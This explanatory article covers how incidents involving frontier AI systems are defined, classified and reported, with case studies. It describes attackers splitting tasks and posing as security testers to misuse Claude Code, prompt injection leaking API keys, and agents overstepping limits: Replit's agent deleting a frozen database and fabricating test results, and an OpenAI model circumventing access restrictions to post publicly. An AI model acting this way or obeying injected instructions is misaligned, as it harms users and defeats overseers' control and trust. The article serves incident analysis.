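# Cyber and operational incidents involving frontier AI systems: how they are reported and assessed

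## What counts as an AI incident

In the broadest sense, an AI incident is an event in which an artificial intelligence system causes harm or comes close to doing so. The term covers events as different as a thief copying a model from the company that trained it, a fraudster using a chatbot to write scam letters, a booking assistant losing a day's orders, and a system under test getting onto the open internet without being told to. The events with the highest stakes tend to involve frontier AI systems, the products and agents that run on the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

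The people in charge have to work out early which kind of event has occurred, because many later decisions depend on it. If an intruder steered the system, they have to find out how the intruder got in. If the system acted uninstructed, they also have to check its other running copies and find out what in its training or surroundings led to the action. The authority to notify and the law that applies may also differ.

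### The parties and the basic terms

A model is the trained program at the centre of an AI system. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers it learns in training. Whoever holds the weights can run the model, with or without the developer's safeguards. An agent is a model with tools, such as a browser or an email account, that let it carry out a task over many steps. During training and evaluation, an agent usually works in a test environment, or sandbox, a computer system that is supposed to have no uncontrolled access to the outside world.

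The same parties turn up in one incident after another:

- The developer trains the model and controls its weights.
- The deployer puts a model or agent to use, usually one that someone else trained. A bank with a customer-service chatbot is a deployer.
- The outside evaluator tests a model on behalf of a developer or a government. Its test environment can itself be the weak point: the column SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* describes how a faulty scenario at one evaluation company, Irregular, lay behind incidents at several of its customers in 2026.
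- The affected party bears the consequences. It may be the deployer's customer, or a stranger who has never dealt with any of the others.
- The authority is the public body that receives reports and may investigate.

One organisation can hold two of these roles, as when a developer sells its own chatbot. Official texts also use "operator" for whoever is running the agent at the time.

### Two official definitions

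The most widely shared definition comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, start from harm. An AI incident, in their definition, is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, "directly or indirectly", to at least one of these:

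- injury to people or damage to their health;
- disruption to the running of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of the laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event that "could plausibly lead" to one of the same harms. Hazards include near misses, which could have become incidents but did not. "Use" includes misuse, deliberate or not, and harm to property includes an organisation's financial losses and damage to its reputation. Harm can also arise while a developer is still building the system. Perset and Aranda place two categories above the ordinary incident. Serious incidents include a death or an irreversible breakdown of critical infrastructure. A disaster, the more severe of the two, disrupts a community and may exceed its capacity to cope. The OECD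 wanted common terms so that regulators in different countries could compare events. *Name it to tame it*, its explanation of the paper, adds that each country can still decide which incidents and hazards to address.

On 16 October 2026 three United States agencies published a voluntary document that defines a control incident and sets out ten practices for handling incidents in training and evaluation. The agencies were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards, the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and the security of sensitive government systems, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks. According to a lawyer's summary in the National Law Review, a control incident is an occurrence in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions"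 that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The definition covers explicit and implicit limits that define the scope of the task or ensure human oversight, so an agent can breach a limit that nobody wrote down. A control near miss is an event that stopped short of a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

The breach does not have to involve a computer break-in. The agencies' examples include an agent that moves physical machinery without authorisation, one that contacts outsiders and one that makes an unauthorised payment. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that a control incident counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the developer.

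The two definitions classify some ordinary cases differently. If an agent gets around the barriers of its test environment, opens a public website and does nothing more, the three American agencies could count that as a full incident. The OECD would count it as a hazard at most, since no harm followed. If a medical chatbot working entirely within its operator's limits gives a patient the wrong dose and the patient falls ill, the OECD would count an incident, but the agencies would not count a control incident. "Near miss" also changes meaning, from an event that almost caused harm under the OECD's definition to one that almost broke a limit under the agencies' definition. A count of AI incidents is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition was used.

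The agencies' full term is "SI control incident", and SI stands for super intelligence. President Trump's executive order of 29 September 2026, which appears in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". It gives the new terms the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in federal law, so a control incident can involve any sufficiently capable agent of today. In the AI field, "super intelligence" ordinarily means a theoretical machine that surpasses human intellect in every domain, as Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* explains. The order also called for a proposed new federal definition within 60 days, so the official meaning may change.

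### Sorting an event

Neither definition divides the whole field into categories. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at a NIST workshop in May 2026, proposes an initial division between events in which the AI system is the object, when someone attacks it, and events in which it is the subject, when its misuse or malfunction does harm. The October document contrasts the target of a cybersecurity incident with the source of a control incident. Together, these distinctions suggest a short procedure.

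1. Did an attacker take part? An attacker is anyone who means harm, and that includes a paying customer.
2. Was the AI system the target, the tool or the source? If the attacker compromised the system itself, the event is a cybersecurity incident. If the attacker directed the system against somebody else, it is a misuse incident. With no attacker, the system is the source, and the next question decides.
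3. Did the agent go beyond its instructions or fail within them? An agent that takes significant actions past its limits produces a control incident. An outage, a loss of data or a wrong action within the limits is an operational failure.

If the event did not happen but easily could have, it is a near miss of the same class. Four invented cases illustrate the procedure.

| Invented case | Attacker? | Role of the AI system | Class |
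|---|---|---|---|
| A former employee uses an old password to copy a developer's model weights. | Yes | Target | Cybersecurity incident |
| A swindler has a chatbot write letters in the name of a pension fund. | Yes | Tool | Misuse incident |
| An agent with orders to tidy one database finds an administrator's password and uses it to open others. | No | Source, beyond its instructions | Control incident |
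| A clinic's booking agent, after a faulty update, gives forty patients the same appointment. | No | Source, within its instructions | Operational failure |

The question of whether an attacker was involved dates back to at least 2021, when a white paper separated unintentional causes, such as user error, from intentional ones, such as poisoned training data. In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that serves the US intelligence agencies, presented the paper again at the May workshop.

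The third question is harder because some cases fall between a mistake and a breach. An agent that misreads a date and deletes the wrong year's invoices has made a mistake in a job it was allowed to do, but it would have breached a limit if it had found a way round a block on deletion. Where the operator never stated the limit, or the action was trivial, applying the words "implicit" and "significant" takes considerable judgement. Human error does not rule out a control incident, because the agencies' examples include the exploitation of a weakness that somebody left open by mistake.

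Some events belong to two classes at once. Suppose an agent under test, assigned to compare prices, guesses the password to a supplier's server and copies the price list. For the operator this is a control incident, because nobody told the agent to do it. For the supplier it is a cybersecurity incident, because a person or program broke into its server, and the supplier has little reason at first to care which. The agencies accept this overlap. Each party has to classify the event from its own position, and one party's classification does not cancel the other's duties.

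### The dispute over prompt injection

A language model receives both its operator's instructions and the material it works on as text, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. In a prompt injection attack, the attacker exploits this by putting an instruction in something the agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the agent follows it. For example, an agent sorting a firm's email opens a message with a hidden request for the customer list and sends the list. The firm never authorised this and had rules against it, so the event looks very much like a control incident.

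The event does not meet the October definition because the agent's action was not "uninstructed". The agencies call an action uninstructed only if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed it, and the hidden line is a direction from an adversary. They apply the same reasoning to a model with an intentional backdoor, a hidden trigger that somebody built into it. The sorting procedure leads to the same result. It classifies the event as a cybersecurity incident because an attacker compromised the agent, even though the attacker then used the agent as a tool.

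A co-founder of the security company Mitiga objects, in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, that the NIST guidance leaves victims exposed. By this account, four developers disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised agent actions in training or evaluation between July and October 2026, and about half of them reached an outside party. None of the affected organisations was training or evaluating an agent, but the guidance is aimed at organisations that do, as The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* also reports. Mitiga sells security services to potential victims, which is a reason for some caution about the proposed remedy, but the gap is still real.

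This criticism combines two separate complaints, though. The definition of a control incident covers the cases on the TechRadar list, in which agents acted without authorisation during training or evaluation. The practices are not addressed to the victims, but they do ask operators to notify the parties whose systems an agent compromised. The exclusion of prompt injection harms other people, such as the firm with the post-sorting agent and its customers, who have lost their data however the instruction arrived. Because the agencies invite voluntary reports on control incidents and near misses, a hijacked agent may never appear in that record.

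Hoefer argues for separating cases where someone tries to make an agent misbehave from cases where the agent crosses a boundary without being told to, even though the two may produce similar headlines. An injection calls for a search for the attacker and better screening of what the agent reads, while an uninstructed breach calls for an examination of the model and its training. If one total included both kinds, nobody could tell whether a rise meant more attackers or less controllable agents. Although this line excludes prompt injection, Raunak and Cihon list it first among their examples of attacks on AI systems, and the ordinary rules for cybersecurity incidents still apply to it.

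The distinction between cyber and operational incidents is useful for naming causes but a poor guide to whom to warn. Operators often can't make it on the first day, because they need a record of what the agent read to tell whether it included an attacker's text. Until someone has checked that record, it is safer to treat the event as both.

### Reporting, disclosure and information sharing

People use the terms "reporting", "disclosure" and "information sharing" loosely, but they involve different recipients. Reporting means formally notifying an authority, whether or not the law requires it. Disclosure means telling the affected parties or the public. Information sharing is the continuing exchange of safety-relevant knowledge among developers, researchers and governments, and it need not concern a particular incident.

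After the break-in at the supplier's server, the developer might notify the authority, the supplier and other developers. The authority can use the report to oversee the industry and spot patterns across companies. The supplier needs to know what the agent took and when, so that it can change its passwords and check for damage. Other developers can use a description of how the agent got out to close the same gap in their own test environments.

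*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes incident reporting as typically one-way, from industry to an authority within a fixed period, and information sharing as continuous and among many parties. The Forum warns against sharing schemes that accidentally trigger reporting duties. Its members have a stake in this advice because they would bear those duties, but the concern is reasonable because a company may share fewer warnings if it fears that doing so will start a legal deadline for reporting. The Forum also distinguishes reporting and sharing from incident response, which means containing the event and recovering from it, and notes that a duty to report does not give anyone the capacity to respond.

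### From computer worms to control incidents

The first practices for handling incidents came from computer security. In 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, disabled a sizeable part of the early internet, and the US government responded by funding an emergency coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University. According to Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, NIST's guidance on incident response goes back to 1991. NIST's main handbook on the subject, Special Publication 800-61, appeared in 2004, and the current revision dates from 2025.

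The interest in near misses owes much to aviation. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report close calls confidentially to NASA instead of to the regulator that can penalise them. In return, the regulator waives some penalties for unintentional violations. Hoefer argues that near misses are useful for AI because they can show what repeatedly comes close to failing, whereas an accident shows what failed once.

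For AI, public collections of incidents came before official definitions. The AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, gathers harms and near harms from deployed systems, and human reviewers decide what goes in. The OECD set up its expert group in January 2023. Two researchers who had worked on the database, Kevin Paeth and Sean McGregor, helped with the 2024 definitions, according to UL Research Institutes' *Digital Safety Research Institute Helps Define AI Safety Terminology*. The OECD also built the AI Incidents Monitor, which finds incidents in news coverage and so misses those inside companies that journalists never hear about. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, then drew 88 possible criteria from four existing sources and cut them to 29 for a common report, seven of them mandatory. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for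 Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that the research literature broadly favours incident reporting but proposes systems with different, even conflicting, designs and aims.

American agencies first approached AI incidents as a security problem. CISA's first AI incident exercise, in June 2024, concerned threats to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system and the systems connected to it, according to SecurityWeek. The federal AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for NIST to include AI in established incident response. The May 2026 workshop followed, and the October document added incidents an agent causes without having been attacked or instructed to cause them.

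According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, NIST has since published its report on the workshop, where participants discussed the need for consistent terms for classifying incidents. NIST now plans to revise Special Publication 800-61. In the plan described in MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, one part of the revision would cover cybersecurity incidents that involve AI, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. A separate document would cover agents that stray from their task during training and evaluation.

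## Attacks carried out with AI systems and attacks on them

Misuse incidents, where the AI system is the tool, and cybersecurity incidents, where it is the target, both have a human adversary. In both, someone other than the harmed party often notices first, and the harmed party can't report the incident until it learns of it.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known misuse case. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, detected a spying operation in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic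 confirmed only a "handful" of successful intrusions. Some coverage blurred the difference between targets and breaches. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, for example, reports at least 30 breached organisations.

The operators built a program that divided each attack into small tasks and passed them to several copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and the operators told Claude that they worked for security firms testing a client's defences. Claude then looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords on other machines and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. People chose the targets and had to approve the move from searching to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of data to take.

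Based on the speed, volume and pattern of the requests, Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In one typical sequence Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. The percentage covers only work during the attacks. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the hardest part was building the program beforehand, which people did. A few minutes of review can also matter more than hours of scanning, especially since Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by claiming to have passwords that didn't work. Klein thinks the same campaign would otherwise have needed a team of about ten. His estimate is probably more useful to a defender than the percentage because it describes how far a small group could extend its reach.

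Anthropic, the developer, was the first to notice this attack, and says it eventually did so because the activity was sustained. Over the next ten days it banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and worked with the authorities. It also told industry partners. Anthropic made the campaign public on 13 November, about two months after first detecting it. It gives no dates for individual notices, and "as appropriate" leaves open whether it notified all of the roughly 30 targets.

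### The complaint that defenders had too little to check

Security researchers usually publish indicators of compromise with a report of this kind. These are traces, such as network addresses or the digital fingerprints of malicious files, that other organisations can look for in their own records. Anthropic published none. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher quoted by CyberScoop, found nothing in the report that a defender could act on and said that existing products already detect the techniques it describes. A consultant quoted in The Stack rated it "90% Flex 10% Value". The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* also identifies the missing indicators as the main gap between Anthropic's account and the best incident investigations. BleepingComputer, a security news site, asked for technical information and got no answer,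 according to its article in the AI Incident Database.

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and other organisations that have information-sharing agreements with it. This partly answers the complaint, because a large technology company could use the indicators to check its systems. But chemical manufacturers were among the targets, and any without such an agreement could not do the same.

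Private sharing also does little to help outsiders test Anthropic's conclusions. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited the company for coming forward but noted that outsiders still didn't know which tasks the AI had really accelerated, how often people stepped in or how reliable the results were. Answering those questions would take prompts, code samples and a record of failures, which only Anthropic and the attackers had; indicators of compromise wouldn't answer any of them. The attribution to China is also hard to check. Klein cited overlaps with earlier Chinese operations, the choice of targets and a nine-to-six working day, and said he could not reveal everything. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, wondered why a state group with its own private models would use an American service whose owner was likely to notice.

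Even so, the account is good evidence that people used Claude in a campaign against these kinds of organisation and that some attacks succeeded. It is weaker evidence of exactly how autonomously Claude acted, because that estimate rests on one company's reading of its own records.

### Misuse cases from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It includes indicators of compromise for several of them, which gives defenders more usable information than they had after GTG-1002. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable and says they aren't typical, so they can't show how common such misuse is. The company found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, its most capable model lines; the attackers used the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models.

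One of the cases is an espionage operation that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 and considers consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a group linked to the Russian state. Anthropic identified more than 20 targets, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies, defence bodies and makers of military drones. The group took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. Its agents checked whether security products detected its malicious software and, if so, altered and rebuilt the software until it went undetected. This is a problem for anyone who relies on published indicators, because a file's fingerprint is of little use once the file has changed.

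Microsoft and Anthropic each saw parts of this operation. The attackers had broken into companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels and used the connection to reach guests' devices. Microsoft's threat researchers described that method publicly in July 2026, two months before Anthropic's report. Microsoft's account explained how the malicious software reached its victims, and Anthropic could add how the attackers had used AI to build and run the operation.

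Other cases involve suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands money not to publish it. One of them broke into a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of the provider's customers. In another part of the same operation, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. Anthropic banned the accounts it found and contacted authorities, industry partners and victims.

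The affiliates also stole API keys, long passwords that let a program use a model at the key owner's expense. They used one victim's key to run attacks for roughly three weeks. Those attacks would at first have looked to the developer like the victim's own activity. A company whose key is stolen in this way could be suspected of an intrusion it knows nothing about.

Stealing access to AI models has become a business, known as LLMjacking. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that Google's incident responders saw fraudulent charges above $100,000 in a single day and totals of up to $1 million before the victims cut off access. The owner of the stolen key may be the first to notice, from the bill. Outside researchers can also discover such attacks before the developer or the owner does. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack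 exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, describes an agent that takes over exposed AI models and uses them to steal passwords and mine cryptocurrency. Researchers at the security company Symantec caught it with a decoy AI service.

### Weight theft and access to restricted models

No leading developer had publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights by December 2026. This is only weak evidence that no theft has happened, because copying the weights leaves the original in place and the developer may not notice. A developer that does notice a theft may not disclose it.

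Some evidence suggests that a capable state could manage it. Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*, a Greek summary of Financial Times reporting, describes security assessments that, according to two unnamed sources, put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below the third of five levels on a scale from the research organisation RAND. At that level a company can fend off ordinary attacks but remains exposed to espionage by technically advanced states. Anthropic accepts that it needs to invest more in defending against such states, while OpenAI points to its many layers of protection.

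In April 2026 a small group gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had withheld from general release. This is the clearest documented case of unauthorised access, though the group apparently did not take the model's weights. The group got in through an Anthropic contractor that one member worked for, according to Fortune (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. It guessed the model's location with the help of information that other hackers had stolen from another supplier, the AI training company Mercor.

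The first public evidence came from the intruders, who had been using the model regularly and gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems and had no evidence that the access extended beyond those systems. Bloomberg found no use of the model in cyberattacks, though the group reportedly still had access when the story appeared. Anthropic could end that access once it had traced it, but it would have no way to cut off someone who held a copy of the weights.

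Officials and companies also complain of large-scale distillation, in which someone trains a model to imitate another model by using its answers. The original weights never leave the developer, though people sometimes confuse distillation with weight theft. The NSA, the FBI and CISA accused six companies based in China of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

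OpenAI made a similar accusation against one Chinese company, Moonshot AI, but said that Moonshot had not hacked its systems. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* reports OpenAI's claim that people linked to Moonshot used specially written prompts to make OpenAI's models reveal reasoning that is normally hidden. OpenAI says it detected the campaign itself and eventually connected more than 15,000 users to similar prompts. It says the campaign began on 1 July 2026 and surged on 24 and 25 July. Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July, so the surge could not have helped train that release, though the earlier requests might have.

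### Prompt injection against a working system

In the most serious example of prompt injection documented in Anthropic's 2026 report, a Russian-speaking criminal group, GTG-50020, attacked a company that sells AI services and runs an automated environment for testing software. The group had previously stolen data from hotel booking and financial technology companies. It put malicious instructions into material the test environment processed, which caused the environment to output the passwords and keys it held, including the company's working API keys for several AI developers.

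The attackers immediately switched to these keys and used them for further attacks on the same company and others. They then tried similar methods on about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. Their stated aim was to gain access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. Anthropic says that every attempt failed, that the keys came from its customers' systems, and that the attackers never compromised its own systems.

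Anthropic, which develops Claude, identified this case from the attackers' use of the model. The company that lost the keys was better placed to find the injected instruction, because the text passed through its test environment. The other AI developers whose keys the attackers took could each have seen any misuse of their own keys, but they wouldn't have learned about the injection or the other targets from the misuse of a single key.

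The damage depended as much on what the test environment contained as on the injection. If the environment had contained no working keys, the model could not have leaked any, even by following the same instruction.

### Compromise of the software supply chain

A product's software supply chain is the set of outside programs and services it depends on. AI products often have long supply chains because the company selling the product may rent the model from one supplier and the computers from another. A break-in at any of these companies can spread to others that have done nothing wrong.

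This happened in October 2026 to customers of Fireworks AI, which runs openly available AI models for more than 10,000 companies. Fireworks discovered a first intrusion on 6 October, according to Greig. On 23 October attackers broke into a cloud provider that hosted some of Fireworks' research machines, and a day later they used that access to reach Fireworks again. Fireworks attributed the first attack to a well-known criminal group with financial motives.

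One of the affected customers was Cursor, the maker of an AI programming tool. The attackers obtained an access key that Cursor had given Fireworks. This exposed information including further login details, which the attackers used to publish a malicious extension, an add-on that users can install. Inc. Russia reports that Cursor told its customers on 30 October and blocked the last activity it detected on 1 November. Fireworks was the first to see an intrusion into its own systems, but it could not directly see what someone might do with a stolen key at Cursor. Cursor could see that, and it also knew which customers to warn.

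Criminals can also pose as resellers of access to AI models. Anthropic describes a group that sold what it claimed was cheap access to Claude, but sent its customers' requests to a different model and installed software that stole their Anthropic logins. The customers had little reason to suspect anything because they still got answers from a model.

The Fireworks breach also compromised model weights. Cybernews' *Uber confirms data breach exposing thousands of drivers’ personal information* lists some customers' weights and datasets among the compromised material. Fireworks, quoted in TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers*, refers to "incomplete models". The models belonged to business customers, so this was not a theft of frontier weights.

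### Exposure of user data

People type confidential material into AI products, and the company that runs the product may pass it on to suppliers. Notion, which makes software for notes and shared documents, used Fireworks to analyse how its customers used AI. UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* gives the sequence of events:

- On 2 November Fireworks notified its partners. At first the companies thought that the attackers had reached only artificial test data.
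- On 3 November Notion cut its connection to Fireworks and deleted the files it kept there.
- On 6 November Fireworks warned that real customer records might be involved.
- On 8 November Notion confirmed that the attackers had obtained transcripts of customers' conversations with its AI.
- On 9 November it began to notify the customers affected, who made up less than 1 percent of its workspaces.

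Most of the transcripts did not include the author's name, but they contained whatever people had typed, which could include passwords. Notion had disconnected Fireworks before it knew that customer data was involved. If it had waited for confirmation, the connection would have stayed open for several more days.

The supplier saw this exposure first, then told the deployer, and the users learned of it last. The order was the same for Uber, which heard from Fireworks on 9 October. Cybernews reports 7,870 affected drivers in three American states, while Inc. Russia reports that Uber is notifying almost 150,000 drivers. The gap may reflect incomplete state filings, but it shows that an early count can be a poor measure of a breach's size.

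Frontier developers are similarly exposed to breaches at their suppliers. In November 2025 Mixpanel, an analytics company that OpenAI used, discovered that an attacker had copied a dataset about OpenAI's API users. The dataset included names, email addresses and approximate locations, according to ITPro's *OpenAI hailed for ‘swift move’ in terminating Mixpanel ties after data breach*. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and said that the breach did not affect ordinary ChatGPT users.

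### The developer has the transcripts and the victim has the damage

A closed model runs under its developer's control, so the developer can usually record each request, the answer and any action the model took. The victim of a misuse incident has its own server logs but no access to the developer's records. In a case like GTG-1002, the server logs may show little that points to AI, because the attackers relied mostly on standard, freely available hacking tools. An unusually fast series of attempts might raise suspicion but wouldn't identify the model.

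Neither the developer nor the victim can give a full account of an attack alone. The developer can't be sure from a transcript what happened on the victim's systems. If Claude reports that it has copied a database, it may have copied public information or nothing at all. The victim can check what is missing or changed and whom the loss affects.

| Party | Usually has | Usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
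| Developer of a closed model | Prompts, answers, the model's actions, account details | Proof of the loss and its consequences |
| Deployer or supplier | Its own system records, the keys it issued, a list of its customers | The attacker's requests under other accounts |
| Victim of an attack carried out with AI | Server records, knowledge of the missing data, costs | The attacker's instructions and often any sign of AI |
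| Outside researcher | Samples of malicious software, traffic to decoys | The developer's transcripts and the victim's records |

This division also affects what each party can report. Anthropic could report a pattern across about 30 targets, whereas each target could at most report its own intrusion. But Anthropic says it can see only the use of Claude, and one politically motivated attacker in its 2026 report used several AI models to check findings. That attacker also mixed its requests with those of the people whose API keys it had stolen, so Anthropic needed to sort its transcripts to tell who had done what.

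The developer of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, may have no transcripts to hand over. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that users can run such a model on their own computers, which makes its use harder to observe. In that case, only the attacker has a complete record, and the first report has to come from a victim, a supplier or an outside researcher.

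## Operational failures in deployed AI products

An AI product can lose data, give bad advice or stop working without anyone attacking it. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) cites an analysis of 169 AI incidents from news reports, 95 percent of which involved no attacker. Those incidents date from 1988 to 2021, before today's agents, and victims can keep attacks out of the news, so the current share without an attacker may well be lower.

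### A deleted database at SaaStr

On 18 July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, posted on X that an AI agent had deleted his live database. He had been trying out Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs code from plain-language requests. The agent erased data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes and repeatedly told the agent to respect it.

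According to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page, the agent also made up test results and data, and wrongly told Lemkin that he could not roll back to an earlier saved version. He seems to have believed this at first, although The Stack found that Replit's quick-start documentation described a rollback feature that covered the database. Vanlightly, a software blogger, writes that Lemkin eventually ran the rollback and got his data back.

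Most of what is known comes from Lemkin's own posts and screenshots. SFist (2025) quotes messages in which the agent wrote that it had "panicked" and called the deletion a "catastrophic failure of judgment". These messages are poor evidence of what caused the deletion. A language model asked to explain a mistake will usually produce a plausible explanation, whether or not it is true, and this one had just given a false answer about the rollback.

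A deletion that breaks an explicit freeze fits the later federal definition of a control incident better than that of an operational failure. But the customer still had to find out what was gone and how to get it back, as in any other data loss.

### An Amazon interruption and an engineer's permissions

The Financial Times reported in 2026 that a service at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies, went down for 13 hours in mid-December 2025. AWS never published its internal report on the cause, and TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* explains that the newspaper relied on four unnamed people. They said engineers had left Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, to fix a problem by itself. The Decoder relays their claim that the agent chose to delete the system and rebuild it.

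Amazon replied that the cause was "user error" and not AI. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service that helps customers track their spending, in one of its 39 regions, and no customer asked about it. Amazon calls the interruption brief but doesn't give its length. It blames a misconfigured role, a set of permissions that gave the engineer more access than intended. Cord Cutters News' *Amazon Reportedly Blames Humans for AI-Made Code That Broke Amazon’s AWS*, which retells the Financial Times story, adds that Kiro inherited these permissions and so made the change without the usual sign-off by several people. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, the ones that serve customers.

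The two sides also disagree about a second outage. In its published reply, Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". The Decoder reports that the company said, more narrowly, that the second incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service. Both statements could be true if an internal system failed, but outsiders cannot check this.

### A result posted in public

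On 20 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had paused its staff's access to a model designed to work unattended for long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes several incidents behind the pause. In one, the model was told to post results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the rules of the public benchmark it was working on called for results to go to GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model followed the benchmark's rules, got around the restrictions on outside access and posted its method publicly.

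OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other competitors had already read it, and six later record-setting entries cite the method. Unlike Lemkin, who could restore his database, OpenAI couldn't undo the disclosure.

OpenAI was both the developer and the deployer, so it could examine the model's full record and change the model itself. It turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to retain instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that tracks the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and says it has seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

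The disclosure doesn't say how long the pause lasted, how many incidents there were or how many staff had access. OpenAI acknowledges that the model may not repeat the same action in a replay, so the test is less conclusive than it sounds.

### An update that made ChatGPT too agreeable

A model update can change a product for all its users at once. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that it flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

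OpenAI recognised the problem by Sunday 27 April. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, though that figure only indicates how many people the update could have reached.

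The sycophancy came from several changes that had each looked beneficial. During training, a model learns to produce answers that score well on a set of reward signals. OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. It believes the changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

Before OpenAI released the update, the standard test results looked good and the small group of users who tried it liked it. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway. The company expected a subtle change, so it did not announce the update in advance, and its release notes explained little.

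The update did not take ChatGPT offline, so a check on whether it was running would have found no fault. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report, distinguishes monitoring whether a system still works as intended from monitoring whether its service stays consistent. Only the first kind could have caught the problem with this update.

OpenAI published both accounts itself. The programmer Willison (2025) found the first "relatively thin" but compared the second, published on 2 May, to a good post-mortem of an outage. The second is more useful to other developers because it explains which warnings the company had and why it overrode them.

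### A model withdrawn overnight

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic disabled two working models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every customer. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that day, it had received a US government directive to suspend access to them for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic said in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) that it had to cut off everyone to be sure of complying. The directive did not give details of the government's national security concern. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

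On 30 June Anthropic announced that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls, and said it would begin restoring access the next day. Willison (2026) also reproduces the announcement. The suspension had lasted nearly three weeks.

For a business that had built its product on Fable 5, the effect was much like an outage, except that no engineer could fix it. The business could switch to another Claude model, but its product might need changes and new tests first. A business that had already tested a replacement would have lost much less time.

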